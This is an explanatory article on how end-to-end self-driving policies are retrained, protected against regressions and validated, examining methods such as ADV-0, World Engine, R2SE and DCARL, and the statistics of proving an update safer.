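The version that did best in simulation approached the stationary vehicle faster than the others, and the safety driver had to brake in three of its five attempts. The team suggests that closed-loop practice may have improved the first step of each plan at the expense of the rest, because the simulator carries out only that step before the policy plans again. Five attempts are too few to rank the versions reliably. If the trained version were no better, a split at least as wide as four successes to one in its favour would still occur by chance about 10% of the time. But the track results show why a doubled success rate in the simulator is weak evidence about performance in a real car.

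Luo and colleagues had to know in advance that pedestrians step out from behind vehicles. Engineers can insert events that the fleet has never recorded, but only those they can imagine and describe.

### An opponent that searches for weaknesses

A program can also search for dangerous situations by itself. ADV-0, which researchers in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Montreal first released in March 2026, sets the driving policy against an attacker that controls one other vehicle. The current version of the paper is *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026). The policy tries to earn as much reward as possible, and the attacker tries to make that reward as small as possible:

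1. A model of ordinary traffic proposes 32 paths for the attacking vehicle in a recorded scene.
2. A quick geometric calculation compares each path with up to five of the policy's recent drives through the scene and estimates the policy's total reward, *J*.
3. The program chooses a path at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−*J*/*τ*), so paths that harm the policy more are more likely. The constant *τ* controls how strongly it prefers the worst ones.
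4. The policy drives against the chosen path and learns by reinforcement learning.

If *τ* is close to zero, the program always chooses the most harmful path, and the policy learns less well. The team thinks such an attacker overwhelms the policy early in training. If *τ* is large, the attacks are too mild to reveal weaknesses.

As the policy improves, the old attacks stop working, so the program regularly retrains the attacker as well. It takes two proposed paths for the same scene and labels the one with the lower estimated reward, *Y*₁, as the better attack and the other, *Y*₂, as the worse one. It then minimises

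−log *σ*(*τ*[*g*(*Y*₁) − *g*(*Y*₂)]), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *g*(*Y*) is the logarithm of the ratio of the path's probability under the attacker to its probability under the original traffic model. The loss falls as the attacker makes the better attack relatively more likely. Because *g* compares the attacker with ordinary traffic, this method also discourages movements that no driver would make. The quick estimates are accurate enough for this purpose, ranking the two paths correctly 80% of the time when the true difference in reward was large.

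Earlier attackers usually looked only for collisions. ADV-0's attacker gains from anything that lowers the policy's reward, so it also finds ways to make the car leave its path or get stuck at a junction. Retraining the attacker raised the share of rare movement types among its attacks from 14% to 25%.

The team trained policies on 400 of Waymo's recorded scenes in MetaDrive, a fast and simple simulator, and tested them on 100 others. It ran the experiment with six reinforcement learning algorithms and five random seeds for each. The tests used recorded traffic and four kinds of attacker, including ones that ADV-0 had not trained against. CAT, an earlier method, chooses attacks by how likely they are to cause a collision.

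| Training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes, average of all five tests | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 32.0% | 64.4% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% | 67.6% |
| ADV-0 without retraining the attacker | 16.7% | 25.8% | 68.3% |
| ADV-0 in full | 15.9% | 24.0% | 71.0% |

ADV-0 cut the average crash rate by a quarter compared with training on recorded traffic. Its policies also completed more of the route, so timid driving is unlikely to explain the drop in crashes. The method also lowered the crash rates of two existing planners that had learned from recordings, from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%. But all these policies drive poorly, and even the best crashed in about one in six scenes of ordinary recorded traffic. The method may do less for a policy that rarely crashes.

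The team also searched Waymo's recordings for another 500 scenes with hard braking, unusual movements or vehicles that came very close to each other. When the other vehicles could react, ADV-0's policies had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for policies trained on recorded traffic. A near miss counts only if no collision follows, and the published results for this test don't include crashes, so the near-miss rate alone can't establish that ADV-0's policies were safer.

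ADV-0 comes with a mathematical guarantee for traffic it has not met. If *J*_real is the policy's expected total reward in real traffic and *J*_attack is its expected reward against the attacker, then

*J*_real ≥ *J*_attack − (√2 *γV* / (1 − *γ*)) √*D*,

where *V* is the largest possible total reward, *γ* is the discount factor and *D* is the KL divergence between the attacker and the original traffic model. In one long training run, the measured divergence was 0.27. With *γ* at 0.99, a common choice, the amount subtracted is then about 73*V*. No policy can do worse than −*V*, so the formula guarantees nothing at these values. For it to rule out even the worst possible result, *D* would have to be below about 0.0002.

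The proof also assumes that real traffic resembles the original traffic model, which learned from recordings. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* states that the guarantee therefore covers only rare but plausible events, not kinds of anomaly absent from those recordings.

ADV-0 therefore only partly overcomes the limits of the recordings. It can find dangerous cut-ins that never took place, without an engineer describing them first, and it can keep finding new ones as the policy improves. But the attacker can only choose a new path for a vehicle already in the scene. It can't put a mattress in the lane or a wall across the road. The policies also receive measurements of their surroundings from the simulator instead of camera images, so they get no practice in recognising unfamiliar objects.

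## Can new training make a policy worse, and what guards against it?

New training can damage a policy's existing skills because the same network weights serve many skills. In World Engine's tests, extra training on ordinary recordings improved ordinary driving but lowered the success rate in hard scenes, and repeated rounds of post-training tended to make the policy unstable. Developers can mix old recordings with the new ones, put new skills in a separate part of the network, keep a trusted policy as a fallback, or check each planned path before the car follows it. All of these have helped in simulation. But a fallback or a check relies on an estimate of what is safe, which is likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations.

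### How one repair can break another skill

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network loses earlier skills while training on new material. Suppose engineers retrain a policy on recordings of debris, and one weight in the network affects both braking for debris and merging onto a motorway. Merging works best with the weight at 1, and braking for debris works best with it at 3. The loss for each skill is the squared distance between the weight and its best value for that skill. The old policy has the weight at 1, so its loss is 0 for merging and 4 for debris.

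If the engineers train only on recordings of debris, the weight moves to 3 and the two losses swap values. The car now brakes for a mattress but hesitates at the end of the slip road. The training never penalized this hesitation because none of the new recordings showed a car merging.

A larger network has more ways to avoid the conflict. If a second weight affected only the response to debris, training could change that weight without changing how the policy merges.

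A regression occurs when an update makes the car behave worse in a situation it used to handle. This can happen because the policy forgets earlier training or applies a newly learned behaviour too widely. Luo and colleagues' policy, for example, learned to brake near every stationary vehicle.

An average score can hide both problems. Suppose a policy passes 9,500 of 10,000 test scenes, and an update fixes 200 of the failures but breaks 100 scenes it used to pass. The score rises from 95% to 96%, but if all 100 new failures involve cyclists at roundabouts, the update has created a serious fault.

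*World Engine* contains two real examples. The table gives open-loop scores for ordinary scenes and closed-loop success rates for hard ones.

| Further training | Score, ordinary scenes | Success, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64 | 73.66% |
| Common recordings | 87.69 | 69.63% |
| Synthetic replays of failed scenes | 82.61 | 87.20% |
| World Engine in full | 88.95 | 88.89% |

Training on common recordings improved the policy's performance in ordinary scenes and apparently reduced it in hard ones, though that drop may be due to chance. Training on synthetic replays had the opposite effect. Only 288 of the 12,146 test scenes are hard, so a 10-point drop in their average open-loop score would lower the overall average by just 0.24 points. A developer who looked only at the overall average would probably miss the drop.

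### Instability over repeated rounds

The full World Engine method improved both columns after a single round of post-training, but a fleet that learns from its failures would need many rounds, because each new policy has new weaknesses. Further rounds tended to destabilise the World Engine policy, which has 58.3 million weights. *World Engine* suggests that the network was too small to absorb more corrections without disturbing what it had already learned.

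It is still unknown whether larger models avoid this or whether better limits on how much training changes the policy would help. Huawei's much larger policy needed fewer corrections because a smaller share of its training scenes counted as failures, but it too had only one round of retraining. TakeVLA's success rate rose over three rounds of retraining on takeovers, which is encouraging. But its method differs from World Engine's in too many ways to attribute the gain to model size, and the average can rise even if the policy gets worse in some situations.

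### Mixing in old data and penalising change

The simplest protection is to keep training on old recordings. In the shared-weight example, training on 80% merging and 20% debris settles the weight at 1.4. The merging loss is 0.16 instead of 4, but the debris loss is still 2.56, so the policy loses most of what it learned about debris. A larger network might learn both skills, but if it can't, the mix only determines which one suffers more.

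Mixing old recordings into the new training data preserves the skills they show. If none of them shows an ambulance approaching from behind, nothing in the mix stops the policy from forgetting to move over for one. A random sample of ordinary driving will contain few such scenes, so the policy may be most likely to forget the skills that were hardest to learn.

The KL penalty discourages the new policy from moving away from the old one. It uses the old policy's probabilities as its reference, so it doesn't need a correct answer for each scene. It can therefore preserve good behavior that no reward describes, such as leaving a polite gap, but it also preserves bad behavior.

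The penalty is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose the old policy waits at a zebra crossing 99% of the time and the new one waits 90% of the time, so it fails to wait ten times as often. The KL divergence in that scene is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.99) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.01) ≈ 0.14.

With the penalty strength *λ* at 0.04, this change reduces the policy's reward by about 0.006 points. A large penalty for hitting pedestrians should prevent the change, but if the reward leaves out the right of way at crossings, a small gain in speed could outweigh the 0.006-point deduction.

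Small changes can also add up over repeated rounds. If developers compare each new policy only with the one before it, a policy that waits 99% of the time can lose half a percentage point each round and wait only 96.5% of the time after five rounds. Comparing every version with the original would limit the drift, but would also hold back improvements the developers want.

### A separate specialist for hard scenes

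Another approach keeps the old weights unchanged and stores what the policy newly learns in an addition to the network. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one version, R2SE, in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Its generalist is the original policy, and its specialist is the same policy with small learned corrections.

R2SE first scores how difficult each training scene is for the generalist:

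difficulty = (1 − planning score) + *β*₁ × perception error + *β*₂ × uncertainty.

The planning score is NAVSIM's, scaled from 0 to 1, and the constants *β*₁ and *β*₂ weight the other two terms. The team kept the hardest 1% of about 100,000 scenes. Keeping the hardest 10% instead lowered the final test score by 0.7 points, probably because many of those scenes were only slightly difficult.

The specialist's corrections are low-rank adapters. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, the specialist uses

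*W* + *AB* / *r*,

where *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *d* columns. Training changes only *A* and *B*. With *d* at 1,000 and *r* at 8, the original table has a million weights and the correction has 16,000. The generalist stays intact, and engineers can get it back by switching the correction off.

The team trained the adapters with GRPO on the hard scenes and some ordinary ones, and kept an imitation loss. They trained several sets of adapters and averaged their plans. When the plans differ widely, the scene is probably unlike those the specialist was trained on, so the car should use the generalist.

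The paper's explanation gives that rule, but its equation and pseudocode reverse it, assigning the specialist the scenes where its plans differ most, so it is unclear which rule produced the results. At the best setting, each of the two policies handled half of the test scenes.

The generalist in the main experiment was a camera version of Hydra-MDP, an existing policy that chooses among thousands of stored paths. All scores are NAVSIM scores out of 100.

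| Version | Avoiding collisions | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 98.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| Specialist, without the imitation loss | 99.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| Specialist, with the imitation loss | 98.7 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| Switching between generalist and specialist | 99.0 | 86.8 | 91.6 |

Without imitation, the specialist avoided more collisions but made less progress than the policy it started from. Imitation restored the lost progress, and switching between the two policies increased it by almost the same amount. Because NAVSIM's score also served as the reward and helped to choose the hard scenes, part of the gain comes from the policy learning what the test measures.

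Liu and colleagues also measured forgetting as the share of test scenes in which the score fell. This share was 41% lower for R2SE than for a policy whose whole planner they retrained with reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, continued reinforcement learning on the full planner lowered the overall NAVSIM score by 3.1 to 7.3 points. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, prevented forgetting well but left more hard scenes unsolved than any other method they tried.

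The R2SE experiment imitated repeated updates by splitting the training data at random into five parts and adding them one at a time. R2SE improved at every stage. But random parts of one dataset contain the same kinds of driving, so this test is easier than updating a policy for a fleet that encounters snow one month and a new type of junction the next.

The closed-loop results in CARLA are less convincing. On Bench2Drive, R2SE raised the success rate of TransFuser++ from 67.3% to 69.5%, or about five more routes out of 220. SimLingo's results vary by about as much between runs. The average over five driving skills rose from 64.4% to 67.8%, but success at merging fell from 58.8% to 53.3%. Judging by the percentages, the merging and overtaking figures appear to be swapped in one row. If so, overtaking got worse instead, from 57.8% to 53.3%. A drop of a few routes may be chance, but a reader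 who looked only at the average would miss it.

A clearer regression appeared when the team added R2SE to VAD, a weaker policy. In scenarios with accidents and aggressive drivers, VAD got stuck less often but broke more rules or hit more things. Its average route completion rose from 58% to 85%, but its infraction score, where 1 means no infractions, fell from 0.77 to 0.48, and its overall driving score dropped from 44.0 to 41.2.

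### A default policy as a floor

R2SE does not guarantee that the specialist is better where the car uses it. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) try to provide this guarantee in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. Their method, DCARL, keeps a default driving policy and uses the learned policy only where a worst-case estimate of its performance is better than the default policy's. They call the result "guaranteed continuous improvement", meaning that more training never makes the car perform worse.

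The idea grew out of work at Tsinghua University. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version, in which the learned policy intervened only when the rule-based policy seemed to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy was high.

The worst-case estimate is a lower bound. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, defines such a bound, *Q*_low, by

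P(*Q* ≥ *Q*_low) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where *Q* is the true expected total reward of an action and *δ* is a small probability of error. To estimate it, the developers train several networks on different random samples of the same recordings. If there are plenty of recordings of a situation, the samples resemble each other and the networks agree. If there are few, one network may have trained on a near miss that another never saw.

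Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across traffic. The default policy would keep waiting, which is worth 0.5. The learned policy would turn now, and five networks estimate what that is worth:

| Recordings | Five estimates for turning now | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, −0.4 | 0.56 | −0.4 |
| Many | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

With few recordings, the average estimate is above 0.5 but the lowest is far below it, so the car waits. With many recordings, even the lowest estimate is above 0.5, so the car turns. The car therefore starts with the default policy and uses the learned one more often as recordings accumulate.

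Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested DCARL in simulation and on an experimental car, and found that it matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of training. They also demonstrated it on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. Yang Diange, who led the team, said that larger tests on open roads were still to come (CGTN, 2023). A demonstration can show that the method runs on a real car, but checking a guarantee about rare situations would take far more driving.

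A related method from the group uses votes instead of the lowest estimate. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lets the learned policy act if its average estimate is at least as high as the default's, a large enough share of the networks rate it higher, and training has covered both actions often enough. In the example with few recordings, four of the five networks rate turning higher than waiting. A threshold of 70% would let the car turn, while the worst-case rule would make it wait.

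They tested this method in CARLA on a left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights. Each version of the policy made 1,000 attempts, and an attempt failed if the car crashed or stood still for about five seconds. Even poorly trained versions, when combined with the default policy, did better than the default alone, and the results improved with more training. The test covered only this junction.

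### What "guaranteed" assumes

Comparing single decisions can, in principle, guarantee the result of a whole drive. Let *V*_d(*s*) be the expected total reward if the default policy drives from state *s* onwards. Suppose that at every state, the combined policy chooses an action that is worth at least *V*_d(*s*), assuming the default policy takes over straight afterwards. Applying this at the first step, then the second, and so on gives

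*V*_d(*s*₀) ≤ E[*r*₀ + *γV*_d(*s*₁)] ≤ E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*V*_d(*s*₂)] ≤ …

The right-hand side approaches the expected reward of the combined policy, so the combined policy can't be worse than the default. Zhou and colleagues train their networks to estimate this kind of value, where the default policy takes over after one action.

The argument holds for true values, but the car has only estimates. Even if the five estimates in the example were independent draws from the correct range of possibilities, the true value would be lower than all of them one time in six. Reducing that to one time in 20 would take 19 networks.

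In an unfamiliar situation, the networks may also agree because their training data has the same gap. If every recording of a stopped lorry shows it pulling away soon afterwards, all the networks will predict that it will move, however the developers sample the recordings. The requirement for enough training doesn't solve this, because it is based on how often training has used a situation, and Zhou and colleagues note that a single recorded event can be used many times.

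A floor also guarantees only that the car will drive at least as well as the default policy, so if that policy drives badly in a strange situation, the car may drive just as badly. The default policy in the left-turn test uses a simple forecast, such as other vehicles continuing straight, to look for a collision-free path, and brakes if it finds none. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* assumes that a planner that accounts for every possible movement of other road users can avoid failure, and it excludes crashes that no action could prevent.

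Both of these 2023 methods take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, so their estimates don't cover a pedestrian whom the cameras missed. The guarantee also applies only to reward, and the left-turn reward covers only collisions, finishing the turn and getting stuck, so the car could cut off a cyclist without lowering its reward.

A policy can get worse with new training and still outperform the default policy. If the default scores 0.5, for example, one version could score 0.8 and the next 0.6. DCARL's claim that training never lowers performance is therefore stronger than a claim that the policy stays above the default, and it depends on the worst-case estimates staying correct as the data change.

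Developers can also test each policy update instead of each decision. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a policy only when the data support an improvement at a chosen confidence level. Raising that level from 70% to 90% produced fewer updates and steadier progress, because the car had to collect more data before each update. If each update independently had a 90% chance of improving the policy, the chance that ten in a row would all improve it would be only 35%. At 70%, it would be 3%.

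Caution also slows learning. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving Based on Data-Driven Risk Quantification Model* (2024) argues that safety constraints can leave a policy with too little exploration. A car that always waits at a junction never records what happens when it turns, so its estimate of that outcome stays uncertain. It needs simulation or recordings of other drivers to improve the estimate.

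### Correcting or checking each path

In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) freeze the existing policy and add two networks that run while the car drives. An adapter generates several corrections to each planned path. A value model estimates each corrected path's route following, lane position, collisions and speed over the next several steps, and the car follows the best one.

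To train both networks, the team bent, shortened and slightly disturbed the policy's plans in HUGSIM, the simulator built from recordings. The team discarded drives that strayed too far from the original path, so the value model's training data contains few large swerves, which a car may need in an emergency.

On 70 of the training scenes, the method raised the UniAD policy's driving score from 19.4 to 66.4 out of 100 and VAD's from 31.9 to 67.0. It also raised the score of a stronger policy, LTF, from 46.7 to 60.0, but LTF's scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road fell by 0.5 and 1.2 points. LTF completed 93% of the average route, up from 65%, so it had more opportunities to collide or leave the road. Lin and colleagues also found improvements in unseen and dangerous scenes, though they tested only ten dangerous ones.

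AutoAgent0, which checks each path against fixed rules, gives better evidence of a checker's own effect because its developers added one part at a time to SparseDriveV2 and tested each version. They ran these tests on Fail2Drive's familiar and unfamiliar routes together.

| Version | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
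| With better detection for the checks | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, given true object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checks prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions, but the car finished slightly fewer routes because it often had no better plan and stopped. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but nearly tripled the collisions. Choosing among those manoeuvres at random was worse than stopping. The developer of a real car would have to decide how many extra collisions to accept for a completed journey, and couldn't decide that from the success rate alone.

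### When the check is wrong

A checker can wrongly reject a safe path, making the car brake or stop for no reason, or wrongly accept a dangerous one. In the AutoAgent0 tests, better detection raised the success rate by 14 points, partly by reducing false detections. About one route in ten still failed when the true position of every object was known, so perception errors were not the only cause of failure.

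*AutoAgent0* also tests a simpler safeguard, a monitor that slowed the car when SparseDriveV2's scores for its possible plans did not clearly favour one of them. The success rate fell from 75.0% to 60.0% on familiar routes and from 52.5% to 32.5% on unfamiliar ones, where such a monitor ought to be most useful. The developers built this monitor as a comparison for their own system and ran each route only once, so a better-tuned version might do less harm. Still, the result suggests that slowing down whenever the policy seems unsure does not necessarily make a car safer.

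Accepting a dangerous path is the more serious mistake, and its likelihood depends on how independent the checker's mistakes are from the policy's. Suppose a policy plans a dangerous path in one situation out of 1,000, and the checker misses 5% of those paths. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 20,000 situations. But if half of the dangerous paths come from an object that both systems fail to see, the checker misses about 53% of them, and one gets through about once in 1,900 situations.

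Waymo's onboard validation layer is the clearest commercial example of a checker. Waymo describes it as a separate AI-based system that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Physical limits should hold in unfamiliar situations too, since a car can never stop in less than its braking distance. But the layer can only check for collisions with objects the car has detected. Lidar and radar help, because they can detect a solid object that the cameras don't recognise.

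Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't explain how much of its perception or training it shares with the main driving system. It also gives no figures for how often the layer steps in, how often it does so needlessly, or what it misses. The intervention rate would help detect regressions. If an update made the main system propose twice as many dangerous paths and the layer caught them all, the crash rate would stay the same, and the regression would show up only in the intervention rate.

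## How can anyone tell that an update is safer before release?

Test driving alone cannot show that an update will reduce deaths. Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need more than 50 years to confirm a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. Developers therefore rely mainly on simulation, where they can make dangerous situations far more common than on the road. One method estimates a crash rate with about 2,000 times fewer simulated drives than simulating ordinary traffic would require. But such estimates are only as accurate as the simulator, and recent checks of simulators cover average driving much better than they cover crashes.

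### What a drive without crashes proves

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a certain value of *p* would make a clean record less than 5% likely, testers who observe a clean record can rule that value out with 95% confidence. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

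When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that they should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for that side effect.

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a car is at least that safe takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

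Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

Less serious events are more common, so they require fewer miles:

| What the testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
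|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row gives the distance at which the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Both rows treat the human rate as known exactly, although many crashes go unreported and the rate changes over time.

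Comparing two versions of the software takes even more driving, because the testers have to estimate both crash rates. If the old version crashes as often as human drivers do and the new one crashes 20% less often, each version would have to drive about 146 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the new version would take more than eight months to drive that far, and the developer may well have replaced it by then.

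### Which earlier miles still count

A retrained policy has no driving record of its own. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that software changes can require renewed evidence. In a modular system, engineers who replace only the controller can keep most of their evidence about perception. But retraining an end-to-end network can change its response to any image, so it is harder to tell which old results still apply.

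Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same recordings and count the miles where their plans agree, but high agreement wouldn't show that the update is safer. If the plans differ in 1% of the miles, that 1% may contain most of the danger. Small differences can also add up once the new version controls the car.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a method from NVIDIA, offer a way to give old results partial credit. Testers measure something, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, for both versions in *n* matching situations. They also have *k* measurements from other situations for the old version only. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two versions' results, the variance of the new version's estimated average is

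(1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)) × the variance from the *n* new drives alone.

Suppose there are 100 drives with the new version and 10,000 additional drives with the old one. If the correlation between the two versions' results is 0.5, the combined estimate is only as precise as one from 133 new drives alone. With a correlation of 0.9, it matches the precision of 505 new drives, and with 0.99, about 3,400.

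The team's experiments used simulators, not an older policy, as the source of extra data. The formula is also of little use for crashes. If neither version crashes in any of the matching drives, the correlation cannot be estimated from them.

### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

A short drive can establish little about whether an update is safer, as the road test in *World Engine* shows. Huawei's updated policy drove a route of about 65 kilometres twice by day, mostly on urban motorways and elevated roads, and a route of about 70 kilometres through residential streets once at night. The safety driver never had to intervene. The base policy needed one intervention, when a car in the next lane began to merge and the policy tried to accelerate instead of slowing down. The other driver had to abandon the lane change.

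By the rule of three, zero interventions in 200 kilometres is compatible with a true rate as high as 3/200, or one every 67 kilometres. The base policy's single intervention is compatible with anything from one every 36 kilometres to one every 7,900, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

The comparison between the policies is no more informative. If they were equally good and drove the same distance, a single intervention would favour the update half the time by chance. The smallest result to fall below the usual 5% threshold would be five interventions for the base policy and none for the update, which has a probability of 1 in 32. If the base policy needs an intervention every 200 kilometres, five would take 1,000 kilometres on average, and the updated policy would have to drive the same distance without any.

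That assumes a perfect update. If the update instead reduced interventions by 45.5%, the largest reduction in collisions that Huawei measured in simulation, each policy would have to drive about 9,000 kilometres, 45 times the length of the actual test, for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

*World Engine* nevertheless states that the road results show that its safety gains transferred from simulation to production vehicles. The recording of the failed merge is useful evidence that the base policy had a dangerous weakness, but weaker evidence that the update fixed it, because the updated policy faced a similar merge rather than the same one.

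### Replaying known situations

Developers can test an update and the version it replaces on the same library of recorded situations, including every failure they have already found. The update then can't do better merely because it faced easier situations. This is a good way to find regressions, as long as developers keep some of the library out of the training data.

The share of situations passed does not measure safety on the road, though, because rare events make up far more of a library than of ordinary driving. Suppose a library is half cut-ins and half mattresses in the lane, while on the road a cut-in happens every 1,000 kilometres and a mattress appears every million. The share passed would give both equal weight, although cut-ins are 1,000 times as common on the road.

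| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per cut-in | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Crashes per mattress | 50% | 10% |
| Failures in the library | 25% | 5% |
| Crashes per million kilometres of road | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The new version fails a fifth as often in the library but crashes 40% more often on the road. If developers know how often each type of situation occurs on the road, they can correct for this by weighting each type by its frequency.

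An update that drives differently from the recorded car also needs closed-loop simulation. Huawei's simulated tests covered about 3,000 kilometres of eventful driving, 15 times the distance of the road test. But *World Engine* acknowledges that its traffic model doesn't yet capture all the ways people behave on the road, particularly pedestrians and cyclists. Even billions of simulated miles can't establish a real crash rate if the simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes more or less often than real ones.

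### Making crashes common, then correcting for it

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) presents a way to create frequent crashes and still estimate how often they would happen in normal traffic. Most simulated drivers behave like drivers in recordings. At selected moments, a neural network makes the vehicle that poses the greatest risk much more likely than a real driver to perform a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

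The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, using only the moments when a crash was possible. In the simplest highway test, this removed 99.8% of the time steps. Liu and Feng later recommended this solution to the curse of rarity.

After the tests, each crash receives a weight:

weight = (probability of the traffic's movements in normal driving) / (their probability in the test).

The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests. Suppose a driver cuts in at a certain point once in 10,000 normal drives, and the test raises this rate to one in 10. Then 10,000 tests produce about 1,000 cut-ins. If the car crashes in 50 of them, the raw crash rate is 0.5%. But each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated rate in normal traffic is 50 × 0.001 / 10,000, or five crashes per million drives. Ten thousand normal drives would have produced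 about one cut-in and probably no crash.

The table gives the number of drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Normal traffic | Accelerated traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
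| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car running open-source driving software reacted to virtual vehicles around it. The figure of 25 million normal tests is calculated from the estimated crash rate, not a count of tests actually driven.

A test that produces more crashes is not always better. On the two-lane highway, the accelerated traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as normal traffic but reduced the number of drives needed by a factor of only 2,100. Crashes with large weights dominate the estimate, so most of the others add little. With another training method, the hostile drivers caused more and more crashes, yet the final estimate was too low. The test must also leave some chance of every movement that could cause a crash in normal traffic, because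 weighting cannot correct for a kind of crash that the test never includes.

This approach suits software updates because the hostile traffic doesn't have to be retrained for each one. The same traffic gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model it hadn't been trained against, again about 1,000 times faster. But estimates with a 30% margin of error can't confirm a 20% improvement. Confirming one would take roughly ten times as many drives with each version, which is easy in simulation but laborious on a track.

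Feng and colleagues varied only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, so their tests can't estimate how often a car would hit a mattress or miss a stop sign covered in snow. The researchers also checked their estimates against simulated normal traffic, not against real crash records. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the real crash rate from cut-ins would be twice the estimate.

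### Does the simulator match the road?

A simulator that is too easy makes an update look safer than it is, while one that is too hard leads engineers to look for faults the car doesn't have. ReCogDrive's simulator may have been too easy, since the version that did best in simulation did poorly with the dummy pedestrian on the track.

Simulators can go wrong in the images they draw, in how the car responds to its controls, or in the behaviour of traffic. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the first two with a miniature car on indoor tracks. They ran matching tests in four ways:

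- Everything was simulated.
- The real car drove, but received simulated camera and depth data.
- The real car drove with its own sensors, and software added virtual obstacles to the sensor data.
- The real car drove among real obstacles.

Full simulation underestimated how much real drives vary. Using the real car removed the errors in simulated movement but not those caused by artificial images, which affected its driving more. Real sensor data with virtual obstacles came closest to the fully real tests and best reproduced their failures. The experiment used stationary obstacles at low speed, so its numbers don't apply to city traffic, but it is a reason to worry about policies like World Engine's, which are trained and tested on rendered images.

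Rendered images can be good enough for testing in ordinary scenes. *RealEngine* (2025) tested policies trained on real data on both the original sensor recordings and a simulated copy, and the NAVSIM scores differed by only about 1%. This was an open-loop test, so the simulator only had to render the street from the cameras' original positions, which is the easiest case. Similar scores also don't guarantee similar plans, since a policy could fail one scene with real images and a different one with simulated images.

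In *Sim2Val*, NVIDIA paired 138 real drives through junctions with simulated reconstructions of them, using the same policy, and added 781 simulated drives. Real and simulated results had a correlation above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and how well the car kept to the middle of its lane. The simulated drives cut the variance of the estimated closest distance by 82.9%. Without them, the same precision would have required 807 real drives.

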